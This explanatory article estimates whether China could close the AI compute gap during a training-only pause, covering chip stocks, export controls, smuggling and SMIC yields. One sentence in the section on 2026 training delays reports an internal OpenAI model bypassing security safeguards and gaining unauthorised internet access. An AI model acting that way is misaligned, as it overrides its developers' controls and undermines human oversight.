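# Could China's AI chip industry catch up during a pause on frontier AI training?

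## What a training-only pause is, and why chips matter to it

A training-only pause halts AI training runs above a set size but lets companies run existing models without limit and lets manufacturers keep making chips. Training produces a model by using a cluster of chips to process an enormous body of data and adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Running the model afterwards is called inference. The weights stay fixed, and the chips compute a reply to each request.

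Regulators would most naturally define the "largest" runs by the total number of operations performed. That total is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each, the share of that speed the software achieves, and the running time. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, each capable of about 2 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, would perform roughly 7 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days at 40% efficiency. A threshold at that level would limit only the total for each run, so a company could own a million chips and comply as long as it never used enough of them on one run for long enough to exceed it. The compute stock, meaning the total AI computing power a country or company has installed and working at a given date, can therefore keep rising throughout the pause.

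Much other work also continues. Laboratories can train smaller models and run experiments below the threshold. Chip designers can finish their next generation, factories can make it, and builders can complete data centres to house it. Some proposals would also restrict chip production, which would change the calculation entirely. A pause might bind the United States alone or both it and China. Factories keep running in either case, so the chip count begins the same way, but a US-only pause would let Chinese laboratories use their chips for large training runs during it.

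If both sides do stop, the best models stay roughly where they are while the hardware behind them keeps changing. When training resumes, each country starts from whatever it has accumulated. Chips are also useful during the pause. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, argues that as AI improves, extra compute increasingly turns into more AI researchers, more parallel experiments and more AI workers across the economy. Much of this relies on inference, which a training-only pause still allows.

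### Pacing, and the company delays of 2026

The American debate in the autumn of 2026 was mostly about "pacing", which is a different proposal from a training-only pause. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, set it out in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress" (Amodei, 2026). He wants companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have. His plan begins with evaluators who have employee-like access inside each company, followed by common standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democracies, and finally an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. One mechanism he suggests, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, is a system of checkpoints. When a model reached a defined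 level of capability, its developer would have to show evidence of specific safety properties before advancing or deploying it. A training-only pause is triggered by the size of the training run instead of the model's capabilities.

In November, Amodei (2026) also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. His essays are therefore poor evidence on whether a training-only pause would do much harm or little.

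Individual companies held back training in 2026. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Axios reported on 30 November that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Pre-training is the first and usually the most compute-intensive stage of training, so this delay is close to what a pause would require. But Anthropic chose to delay without an incident forcing it to, it can end the delay whenever it likes, and no rule stops competitors from training in the meantime.

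Anthropic announced an experimental waiting period along with the delay. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. This waiting period restricts one use of a finished model, a use that a training-only pause would permit from the first day.

The closest published analysis is *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology. It considers two cases. In one, the United States restricts its laboratories' inputs or methods, for example by limiting compute or the use of AI to automate AI research. In the other, laboratories keep building models but hold back finished ones for longer safety tests. A training-only pause is a narrow version of the input restriction, since it limits compute only for training. ChinaTalk's conclusions apply to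 such a pause only if they are adjusted for that difference.

### The dispute over China

The main political objection to any slowdown is that China would use the time to catch up. President Trump told reporters in Ireland on 13 September that the United States leads China in AI and that he wants to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", as Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, reported for the Associated Press. House Speaker Mike Johnson addressed something closer to a pause, saying there could be no moratorium on AI development without losing the edge to China. Reuters first reported his remarks, and Qi (2026) relayed them in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Neither man explained how China would catch up. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan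 is a gift to China*, offers a mechanism for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. He argues that China already leads in these and that inspections and release tests would hold back American ones. He may be right, but his argument does not address computing power.

The other side's reply is mostly about chips. Parrack puts the American advantage in AI compute at nine to one and considers it the real edge over China, more than a few months' lead in research. ChinaTalk concludes that restricting inputs would take away a chunk of the United States' lead but probably not all of it. One reason is that each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute of the step before, so a laboratory that gives up a large share of its compute falls back by less than that share suggests. This also reduces the value of any chips China adds. Another reason is that Chinese laboratories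 learn from American models and methods. ChinaTalk estimates that they trail by six to seven months and would trail by 13 to 14 without this help. A halt to large American training runs would eventually leave them with nothing newer to learn from.

All of this depends on China's chip shortage lasting as long as the slowdown. Among the objections to his own case, Parrack lists the possibility that export controls could fail during a slowdown. In a blog commentary, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi judges the American lead to be larger than Amodei does and the worry about China to be manageable, but doesn't support this with a count of chips. Such a count can test one version of the critics' claim, which is that a pause would give China time to build the factories it lacks, so that it would have more compute relative to the United States when training resumes.

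### How an AI chip is built

An AI chip is a package containing several pieces of silicon. The logic die does the arithmetic. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits beside it and supplies data fast enough to keep it busy. Makers produce HBM by stacking dies of ordinary computer memory, which is difficult in itself. The logic die and the HBM both sit on an interposer, usually another piece of silicon, whose dense copper wiring provides thousands of short connections between them. Joining all these parts is called packaging.

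Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, puts the maximum size of a single logic die at about 850 square millimetres. To get more arithmetic per chip than one die can supply, designers place several side by side. Nvidia's Blackwell generation joins two large logic dies and eight stacks of HBM in one package. How much arithmetic each die can do depends heavily on the process node, the generation of chipmaking technology that determines how densely transistors can be packed.

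A factory that runs short of any one part cannot finish the chip, so output follows the scarcest part. For a chip of the Blackwell pattern the rule is:

finished chips = the smallest of (good logic dies ÷ 2), (good HBM stacks ÷ 8) and (packages the assembly lines can complete)

If each AI chip needs two logic dies and eight stacks of memory, a maker with 1,000 working dies and 2,000 working stacks can finish only 250 chips before the memory runs out. Another 1,000 logic dies would not increase that number. Some dies, stacks and finished packages also fail, and the share that works (the yield) differs at each stage. Estimates that convert a Chinese factory's output of logic dies straight into AI chips leave out the memory and packaging limits. For Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, Epoch AI finds that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the part in shortest supply in 2026.

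Training and inference also have different hardware requirements. A frontier training run uses tens of thousands of chips that constantly exchange results and sit idle while they wait for one another, so its speed depends heavily on the links between chips and the software that schedules them. Inference runs on smaller groups of chips and has two stages. In prefill, the model reads the request, which takes a lot of arithmetic for each byte of data moved. In decode, it writes the answer piece by piece and must repeatedly read its weights, so memory speed limits how fast it can write. Huawei has designed two versions of its Ascend 950 chip around these stages. The 950PR, meant for prefill, has memory that moves 1.6 terabytes a second, and the 950DT combines the same logic die with HBM that moves 4 terabytes a second.

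### Adding up unlike chips

Chips differ too much for a count of units to be a good measure of computing power, so it is usually measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 on paper. Epoch AI divides each chip's total processing power by that of an H100, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Total processing power is essentially peak speed times the number of bits in the values the chip works on, so chips built for different levels of precision can be compared on one scale. For example, the Ascend 950 can perform 2 quadrillion operations a second on 4-bit values or 1 quadrillion on 8-bit values. Both give the same total processing power, about half that of an H100.

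Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, about a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million. But Huawei's annual output, the computing power added by the chips it makes in one year, would be 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Huawei's share is smaller by this measure because its average chip is worth about 0.6 of an H100, while Nvidia's is worth nearly 4.

These figures imply a gap of roughly 25 to one, against Parrack's nine to one. The two estimates don't conflict, because Epoch AI compares a single year's production by two companies, while Parrack compares the compute of two countries. Nvidia sells to the whole world, and China has foreign chips as well as Huawei's, so counting all of Nvidia's output as added American compute, or Huawei's output as all of China's added compute, would overstate the gap between the countries.

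H100-equivalents don't account for memory, the number of chips that can work together as one fast system, the type of workload or the quality of the software. The 950PR and the 950DT are equal in H100-equivalents, although one moves data two and a half times as fast as the other. The unit can therefore overstate or understate a chip's usefulness. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's chips deliver less in practice than their rating on paper, because Huawei's software is far less mature than Nvidia's. But Nvidia's B300 has 6.75 times the 4-bit arithmetic of the 950DT and only twice its memory speed, so the hardware gap in decode is much smaller than the gap in arithmetic. Inference is the main large-scale use still allowed during a training-only pause, and for inference a comparison in H100-equivalents may make China look weaker than it is. For the large training runs after the pause, the same comparison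 probably makes China look stronger than it is, because it leaves out software and the links between chips.

### What export controls restrict

US and allied export controls restrict sales to China of advanced AI chips, HBM and chipmaking machines. The controls on finished chips limit what Chinese companies can buy. The controls on HBM limit how many chips Huawei can complete, even when it has spare logic dies. The controls on machines limit what Chinese factories can make, and they take the longest to get around.

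The most important of these machines are for lithography, the printing of circuits with light. China has older machines that use deep ultraviolet light (DUV), but the controls bar sales to it of newer ones that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV). A factory with only DUV machines can still print finer features by exposing the same layer several times, but each extra exposure slows production and raises cost and the risk of error. Epoch AI expects the controls to keep SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, from exceeding the transistor density of a 5-nanometre-class process until at least the end of the decade.

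Some restricted goods still get into China, and the controls do nothing about those already there. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, found logic dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei stockpiled and smuggled large amounts of both in 2024 and 2025 and will use up the stockpile in 2026. So China's recent output is a poor guide to what its own factories could sustain through a long pause.

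In Senate testimony in December 2025, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. He spoke for Anthropic, which competes with Chinese laboratories and has long favoured tight export controls. Critics of a slowdown could still accept his point, which makes what happens to the controls during a pause as important as the pause itself. A training-only pause would not in itself change the controls. A negotiated pause might, since Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects Beijing to refuse any deal that leaves it permanently second.

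### What time changes and what the pause changes

China's chip industry will change a great deal over two years whether or not anyone pauses training. SMIC will add capacity, Chinese memory makers will learn to make more HBM, and Nvidia will bring out faster chips. Epoch AI projects, without assuming a pause, that Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM will shrink from 73 times Huawei's supply in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. If a pause had begun in 2026, an observer in 2028 could have cited that narrowing as proof that the pause let China catch up, even though it would have happened without one.

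The effect of a pause is the part that would not have happened anyway. American companies might order fewer chips once they had no large runs to feed, or might order as many as before to serve more users. Either government might alter its subsidies or its export rules because of the pause. To isolate these effects, the estimate has to compare two futures at the same date:

effect of the pause = compute ratio on the end date with the pause − compute ratio on that date without it

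Comparing the ratio at the start of a pause with the ratio at the end can give the wrong idea of the pause's effect. To use invented numbers, if Parrack's nine-to-one ratio would rise to twelve to one over two years without a pause but only to eleven to one with a pause, the comparison would suggest that the pause helped the United States, when it actually reduced the US lead relative to no pause. If the ratio would instead fall to seven to one with or without a pause, the comparison would attribute China's gain to the pause, which had no effect.

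The estimate therefore starts with the chips each country holds on the day a pause begins. It then adds what China can produce, which depends on how many logic dies SMIC can make with its existing machines, when Chinese lithography machines could lift that limit, the supply of HBM, and the performance of Huawei's finished chips and clusters. The next step is to account for the pause's effect on chip orders and factory building in each country, for which the company delays of 2026 provide a first, small test. Together, these steps give the balance of compute on the day training resumes, with and without the pause, and provide a basis for assessing which terms would preserve or shift that balance.

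## Counting the AI chips each country holds when a pause begins

At the end of 2025, the AI chips in China had about as much computing power as 2 million H100s, and those in the United States about as much as 14 million. Chinese companies rented perhaps another million H100-equivalents abroad. The Chinese figures are much less certain than the US one because there is no public register of AI chips and some of China's arrived illegally. Researchers start with chip companies' sales and then try to work out where the chips went.

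### From sales to a stock

For each country the calculation is:

compute stock = the sum, over every type of chip, of (chips acquired − chips retired) × speed relative to an H100

Nvidia rarely discloses how many chips of each type it has sold, so Epoch AI estimates the numbers by dividing the company's revenue from AI computing by an estimated price per chip. Figures from Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, provide a check on these estimates. He said that by October 2025 the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) outside China, and Epoch AI's method gives 4.3 million. For the newer Blackwell generation, his figure works out at 3 million and Epoch AI's at 2.54 million. A Blackwell B200 is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so the Blackwell discrepancy exceeds a million H100-equivalents. That is more than half of China's total but well under a tenth of the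 American total.

Chip retirements have little effect on the count when a pause begins. Epoch AI puts a chip's typical life at three to six years and counts only sales since 2022. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, chips more than four years old provide less than 3% of the total computing power. Retirements would matter more in a long pause, especially for China, which has added newer chips more slowly.

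### What share each country holds

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026) gives the most recent estimate of where AI chips ended up, based on customs records and Chinese production data. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States, about seven times China's share of about 10%, which includes the chips China makes itself.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* gave a much lower Chinese share, just over 5% at the end of 2025. Most of the difference arises because it counted only chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei and left out smuggled chips. Adding about one percentage point for other Chinese designers and about three for smuggled chips brings the total close to 10%.

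*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives an older estimate, for March 2025, that puts China's share at 15% and the United States' at 75%. It adds up the performance of the computing clusters that researchers could identify. The Federal Reserve (2026), which uses Epoch AI's cluster data, treats the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because they include only verified systems. But any list of known clusters misses some in every country, so China's true share could be above or below 15%. Sales and customs data are a better basis for a national total.

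### China's stock, channel by channel

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* is the fullest public count for China. It estimates 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The table uses ChinaTalk's figures for every channel except smuggling, for which it uses the higher estimate in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Each share in the table is a fraction of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that the leading chip designers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

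| Channel | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Running total | Share of world stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD chips bought legally | 463,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 0.46 million | 2% |
| Huawei chips | 701,000 | 560,000–1.1 million (all Chinese designers) | 1.16 million | 6% |
| Chips from other Chinese designers | 204,000 | included above | 1.37 million | 7% |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million | 2.03 million | 10% |
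| Computing power rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | 3.05 million | 15% |

ChinaTalk's overall range is probably too wide. Apart from rounding, its low end is the sum of the channels' low ends, and its high end is the sum of their high ends. The true total would reach either end only if every channel's estimate were wrong in the same direction. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on the computing power needed to train and run Chinese models, also came to about 2.8 million.

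A third, weaker check comes from a reader's comment on ChinaTalk's article. It cites a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. (A petaflop is a quadrillion operations a second.) That equals about 1.6 million H100s if the figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, not far from the table's total for chips on Chinese soil, but only half as many if it refers to 8-bit arithmetic.

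#### Legal purchases up to 2025

Until October 2022, Chinese companies could buy the A100, then Nvidia's main AI chip, and ChinaTalk estimates that they bought about 198,000. After the United States banned those sales, Nvidia offered them the A800 and H800, which could do calculations nearly as fast but had slower links to other chips. Chinese companies bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s before the United States banned sales of those too, in October 2023.

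Nvidia's accounts provide a partial check on these numbers. At Epoch AI's estimated prices, the A800s and H800s would have cost between $4 billion and $6 billion. In congressional testimony, Gregory Allen put Nvidia's disclosed sales to China that year at more than $9 billion. Gaming chips and networking equipment could explain the difference, but if it were all H800s, the count would be too low by at least 100,000.

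Nvidia's next chip for China was the H20, which had fast memory but only about 15% of the computing power of the H200, a chip from the same period. Chinese companies bought nearly 1.5 million H20s before the United States imposed a licence requirement in April 2025. The United States lifted the restriction that July, but China then restricted imports, and sales did not resume.

#### The H200 in 2026

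The H200 counts as one H100-equivalent because it does arithmetic at about the same speed as the H100, though it has much more memory. In January 2026 the United States began reviewing applications for licences to sell it to China case by case. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, which included testing in the United States, a 25% tariff, and a cap on exports to China at half the number shipped to American customers. The US government approved ten Chinese buyers.

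Beijing then held back the chips. The first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, arrived in August. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company's American licence covered up to 100,000 chips, but that most of these had to stay outside the mainland. By November about 600,000 were in Hong Kong, according to two people cited in a Reuters report carried by CNA, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. On 17 November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China, but gave no reason.

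The Hong Kong stockpile has about 30% as much computing power as the mainland had at the end of 2025, so including it would substantially raise China's total. Its size is uncertain. At $25,000 each, 600,000 chips would cost $15 billion, but Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion in sales of licensed Hopper products to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October. Sales in other quarters may explain part of the gap, or Nvidia may still own many of the chips. Until the gap is better explained, the 600,000 chips should be listed separately from those on the mainland.

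#### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI estimates smuggling from both ends of the trade. It first adds up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which come to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Most of these come from two cases. In one, US prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips. In the other, Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported about 50,000 more chips than Nvidia found at its sites. Epoch AI then adjusts for false allegations, chips that never reached China, and undetected smuggling. It assumes that a quarter of diverted chips are detected, with a range of 10% to 80%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. This gives an estimate of about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

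For the Chinese end, it multiplies the number of dealers by the chips each sells. It assumes that between 38 and 150 dealers each sold about 200 to 12,000 chips in 2024, and makes similar assumptions for 2025. After an allowance for chips that bypass dealers, the result is about 700,000. The two estimates are fairly close, but each depends on an input that could be several times too high or too low.

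ChinaTalk's figure, 452,000, is lower partly because Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, which count for more. New evidence can also change these estimates abruptly. ChinaTalk's estimate for 2025 alone rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when the Supermicro case became public.

Trade records provide another check on the number of diverted chips. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the servers in that $3.2 billion gap held the same mix of chips as the Supermicro shipments, they would contain about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Some of these chips may already appear in the known cases, so adding them to the total could count some twice. The research group C4ADS traced diverted chips through six months of government records and says its findings almost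 certainly understate the volume (C4ADS, 2026).

Prices suggest that smuggling has not met demand. CNA reports that by the end of October an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, around three times the price a year earlier. A sharp fall in prices without new legal imports would be a sign that more smuggled chips were getting through.

#### Chinese chips

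ChinaTalk credits Huawei with about 1.25 million chips from 2024 and 2025. Other Chinese designers had sold nearly as many, about 1.2 million, but with less than a third of the total computing power. The largest, Alibaba's T-Head, had sold 470,000 chips, equivalent to about 70,000 H100s. Cambricon had sold 170,000, equivalent to 44,000 H100s. Hygon and Baidu's Kunlunxin each added about 26,000 H100-equivalents, and five smaller companies together added about 37,000.

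Some of these figures stop in mid-2025, so they are probably a little low. Several of the smaller companies plan to go public, and their prospectuses should include more sales data. The conversion to H100-equivalents is harder to check because there are few independent tests of Chinese chips, and some of the chips may not reach their advertised speed.

#### Computing power rented abroad

In October 2023, American rules barred exports of advanced chips to other countries if the chips were for a company headquartered in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the rules did not expressly mention renting out the chips' computing power, and many companies assumed that renting was legal. Data centres in Southeast Asia grew quickly to meet the demand.

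Rented compute is the least certain part of ChinaTalk's count. ChinaTalk adds up estimates for known projects, then applies a multiplier to account for undiscovered ones. The largest source of uncertainty among the known projects is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves ByteDance and the American company Oracle. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* provides an upper limit. It starts with the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, then subtracts chips sold to China, chips sold to companies that do not rent them out, and chips set aside for American laboratories. This leaves about 9 million available to rent. Cloud companies do not disclose China's share of those, so it can only be estimated.

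The delay in sending data over long distances probably wouldn't stop Chinese companies from using chips rented overseas for large training runs, because the chips in a training cluster exchange data mainly with one another. ChinaTalk cites this delay as a reason to doubt that they could, but a commenter on the article disagrees. Chinese restrictions on sending user data overseas may be a bigger obstacle.

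The United States has since moved to close this channel with a rule on remote access, which the Commerce Department's export control bureau announced in November (BIS 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule's main requirement is a licence for chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies.

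The Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s, far fewer than a frontier cluster has. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have until about 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. A count for January 2027 could therefore include a million or more rented H100-equivalents that a count for March would have to leave out.

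### Which chips to count

Which country's total includes the Johor cluster depends on how chips are counted. By location, the cluster belongs in Malaysia's total. If chips were counted by owner, the U.S. total would include any that Oracle owns there, and if they were counted by user, China's total would include those that ByteDance rents there. In the table, China's share is 10% by location and 15% by use. For a pause, it makes sense to report rented chips separately, because Washington can try to cut off China's access to them but has no such power over chips inside China.

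National totals also include many chips that do not train or run frontier models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about a fifth of the world total. Much of the rest ran advertising systems or served cloud customers. National totals indicate what a country could draw on if it had to, but the laboratories' own shares are more useful for comparing the models each side could train on the day a pause ends.

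Delivered chips also take time to start working. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers. Assembly, shipping and installation can then take months. If the stock of delivered chips grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, a three-month delay means that about a fifth of it is not yet running. Those chips should be counted as additions in the first months of the pause. Because the American stock is growing faster, counting deliveries as working chips slightly exaggerates the American lead at the start of the pause.

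The choice of unit matters most for the H20, which ChinaTalk considers arguably better than an H100 for running models. Counting each H20 as a full H100 for inference would raise the total in China from 2 million to about 3.3 million. Chips held by the United States would need to be recounted the same way. Epoch AI publishes an index of inference performance that accounts for memory and links between chips. For a pause that covers only training, chips should be counted by both computing power and inference performance.

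### Errors that distort the count

Double counting is easy because the same chip can appear in several sources. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, once under Oracle and again in its category for other owners. The mistake added about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5% of the world total. Comparing the sum of all owners' chips with total sales exposes such errors.

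Smuggled chips can cause the same problem. Nvidia's worldwide sales already include them, so the right adjustment is to move them from another country's total to China's. Epoch AI has included them in its ownership data since 30 April 2026, although its explanatory page still describes them as excluded. Adding the 660,000 to its current Chinese figure would therefore count them twice. Megaspeed's chips could also be counted twice, since the missing ones may belong under smuggling and those still in its data centres under rental.

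Another mistake is to count dies as chips. Huang said that Nvidia had shipped 6 million Blackwells, but he was counting the two dies in each package separately. Treating each die as a chip would add 3 million chips, equivalent to more than 7 million H100s, mostly to America's total. Nvidia's revenue was too low for it to have sold 6 million chips. At Epoch AI's lowest price of $33,000 each, they would have brought in almost $200 billion, but Nvidia's revenue from all AI computing in the first three quarters of that fiscal year was $111 billion.

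Announced projects and orders are also poor evidence of working chips. CNA notes that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a less powerful card that complies with export rules. These should be counted only once they arrive. A data centre's electricity supply helps show how many chips it can run. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that xAI's original Colossus used 300 megawatts for 200,000 chips, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, the H200s in Hong Kong would need about 900 megawatts, and Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reported that the city could not power them. Huawei's Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia is working, but Epoch AI estimates that it has only 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, the world's largest.

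### An opening balance for January 2027

To estimate how many chips each country would hold if a pause began in January 2027, we add 2026 sales to the end-2025 figures. If world sales kept growing 2.5 times a year, about 30 million H100-equivalents would have been sold in 2026, which is consistent with Epoch AI's forecast of 23 million from Nvidia alone. That would bring the world total to about 50 million. If the United States still held 72% of them, it would have about 36 million.

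Huawei's expected output adds 0.9 million to the 2 million already in China. If smuggling continued at its 2025 pace, it would add another 0.5 million. Other Chinese designers and the H200s allowed into the mainland might together add 0.2 million. The total is about 3.6 million, which gives the United States a lead of ten to one. That is larger than the seven to one implied by Epoch AI's customs data, possibly because American purchases in late 2026 make up a large share of a year-end total. Parrack's ratio of nine to one is between the two.

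Government decisions could quickly change the estimate for China. If Beijing admitted the 600,000 H200s from Hong Kong, the ratio would fall from ten to one to less than nine to one. Huawei would need about eight months at its 2026 production rate to add as much computing power.

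## Estimating how many AI processors SMIC can make

SMIC could probably make enough logic dies for 1.7 million to 11 million of Huawei's Ascend 950 chips a year. Huawei needs enough for about 1.1 million in 2026, so logic dies are probably not what limits its output now. The range is wide because SMIC's published results combine all its process nodes, and outside estimates of its advanced capacity differ by a factor of three. The share of dies that work is also uncertain. If it is much lower than assumed here, SMIC may have no spare dies.

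### Printing fine circuits with DUV machines

In a single exposure, a DUV machine can print lines no closer than about 80 nanometres apart, measured centre to centre. The finest wiring in N+3, SMIC's newest process, has lines 32.5 nanometres apart. Ahmad and Wagner (2026) measured this spacing for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis by slicing through a Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone processor, and reported it in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* SMIC reaches this spacing by multipatterning, which builds up one layer's pattern in several rounds.

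In the simplest multipatterning, the factory splits the pattern between two or more masks (stencils for the light) and exposes the wafer once with each. The tightest layers need a different method. The factory prints a row of widely spaced ridges, coats them with a thin film, and etches away everything except the film on each ridge's two sides. This leaves two thin lines per ridge, at half the original spacing. A second round halves the spacing again. Ahmad and Wagner think SMIC makes N+3's transistor fins, the upright strips of silicon that carry current, by printing ridges 128 nanometres apart and halving the spacing twice to get 32. Further exposures cut the lines wherever the circuit needs a gap.

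N+3's lowest wiring layer also needs two rounds of halving. TSMC's N6 process has a similar density, but its wires are farther apart and need only one round.

Each round adds deposition, etching and cleaning steps, and extra masks add exposures that must line up with the earlier ones to within a few nanometres. If they don't, wires can touch or miss their contacts, and the die fails. These placement errors get worse the further a factory pushes multi-patterning, according to Wccftech's *Huawei’s Kirin 9030 Chip Is Testing The Limits Of DUV-Based Multi-Patterning Lithography*. The extra steps also take time. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC needs about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend chip, compared with about three months for similar nodes at TSMC.

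### SMIC's nodes compared with TSMC's

SMIC's 7 nm-class nodes have improved in modest steps. Huawei used N+2 when it returned to in-house phone processors in 2023, and uses N+3 for the Kirin 9030 and the Ascend 950. From N+2 to N+3, SMIC cut the height of its basic circuit cell and the spacing of its transistor gates by 9.5% each, so the same circuit takes up about 18% less area.

| Process | Million transistors per mm² | Basis |
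|---|---|---|
| TSMC N6 | 108 | Ahmad and Wagner's teardown |
| SMIC N+3 | 113 | Ahmad and Wagner's teardown |
| SMIC N+4 | 138 | Ahmad and Wagner's projection |
| SMIC N+5 | 164 | Ahmad and Wagner's projection |
| TSMC N3P | 224 | Epoch AI |

Nvidia's Rubin chips use TSMC's N3P process, which has about twice the density of SMIC's N+3. Epoch AI expects the ratio to stay near two, because TSMC plans a 1.6 nm-class process by 2028 and a 1.4 nm-class process by 2029.

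The figures for N+4 and N+5 are estimates of what SMIC could reach with the techniques it has left. N+4 would need two rounds of halving on at least one more wiring layer, and Ahmad and Wagner expect it to be harder than the step from N+2 to N+3. N+5 would probably require SMIC to move power wiring to the back of the wafer, which it does not do for N+3. Epoch AI expects the Ascend 970 to be the first Ascend chip made on N+4, in late 2028.

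TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* concludes from its own teardown that N+3 is significantly less dense than the 5 nm nodes of TSMC and Samsung, although some people call it a 5 nm-class process. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Allen told senators that SMIC had been stuck at 7 nm for years without EUV machines. SMIC still seems to be stuck there, although it has increased its transistor density within that class.

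If N+4 increases transistor density by only about 20%, finer printing won't add much to China's computing power during a pause of two or three years. For a larger increase, SMIC would have to process more wafers or get more working dies from each one.

### From wafers to chips

The number of chips that a factory's wafers can support is:

chips per year = wafer starts per month × 12 × dies per wafer × die yield ÷ dies per chip × packaging yield

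Die yield depends heavily on the size of the die. Suppose that defects fall at random on a wafer, with an average of D per square centimetre, and that one defect ruins a die of area A. Divide the die into n tiny squares. Each has a chance of about DA/n of containing a defect, so the chance that none does is (1 − DA/n)ⁿ. As the squares get smaller, this approaches:

yield = exp(−D × A)

Doubling a die's area therefore squares its yield. If a die has a 50% yield, one with twice the area would have a 25% yield.

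Epoch AI assumes, for illustration, that 70% of Huawei's 137 mm² phone dies work, which implies 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At that rate, 12% of 800 mm² dies would work. The Ascend 950 has two dies of about 400 mm², and about 35% of dies that size would work. The older Ascend 910C has two dies of about 665 mm², of which 18% would work. Epoch AI thinks this is why Huawei chose smaller dies for the 950.

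A standard 300 mm wafer fits about 143 complete dies of 400 mm². If 35% of them work, each wafer supplies 50 good dies, enough for 25 Ascend 950s. Making one million 950s a year would then take about 40,000 wafers, or 3,300 a month. Making one million 910Cs a year would take about 140,000 wafers. Packaging failures raise both numbers. If 80% of packages succeed, as Epoch AI assumes, one million 950s would take about 50,000 wafers.

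The result is very sensitive to the defect rate, as the following calculation shows. It leaves out packaging losses.

| Defects per cm² | Yield of 137 mm² phone die | Yield of 400 mm² AI die | Wafers per month for 1 million Ascend 950s a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 84% | 59% | 2,000 |
| 0.26 | 70% | 35% | 3,300 |
| 0.52 | 49% | 12% | 9,400 |
| 0.78 | 34% | 4% | 26,500 |

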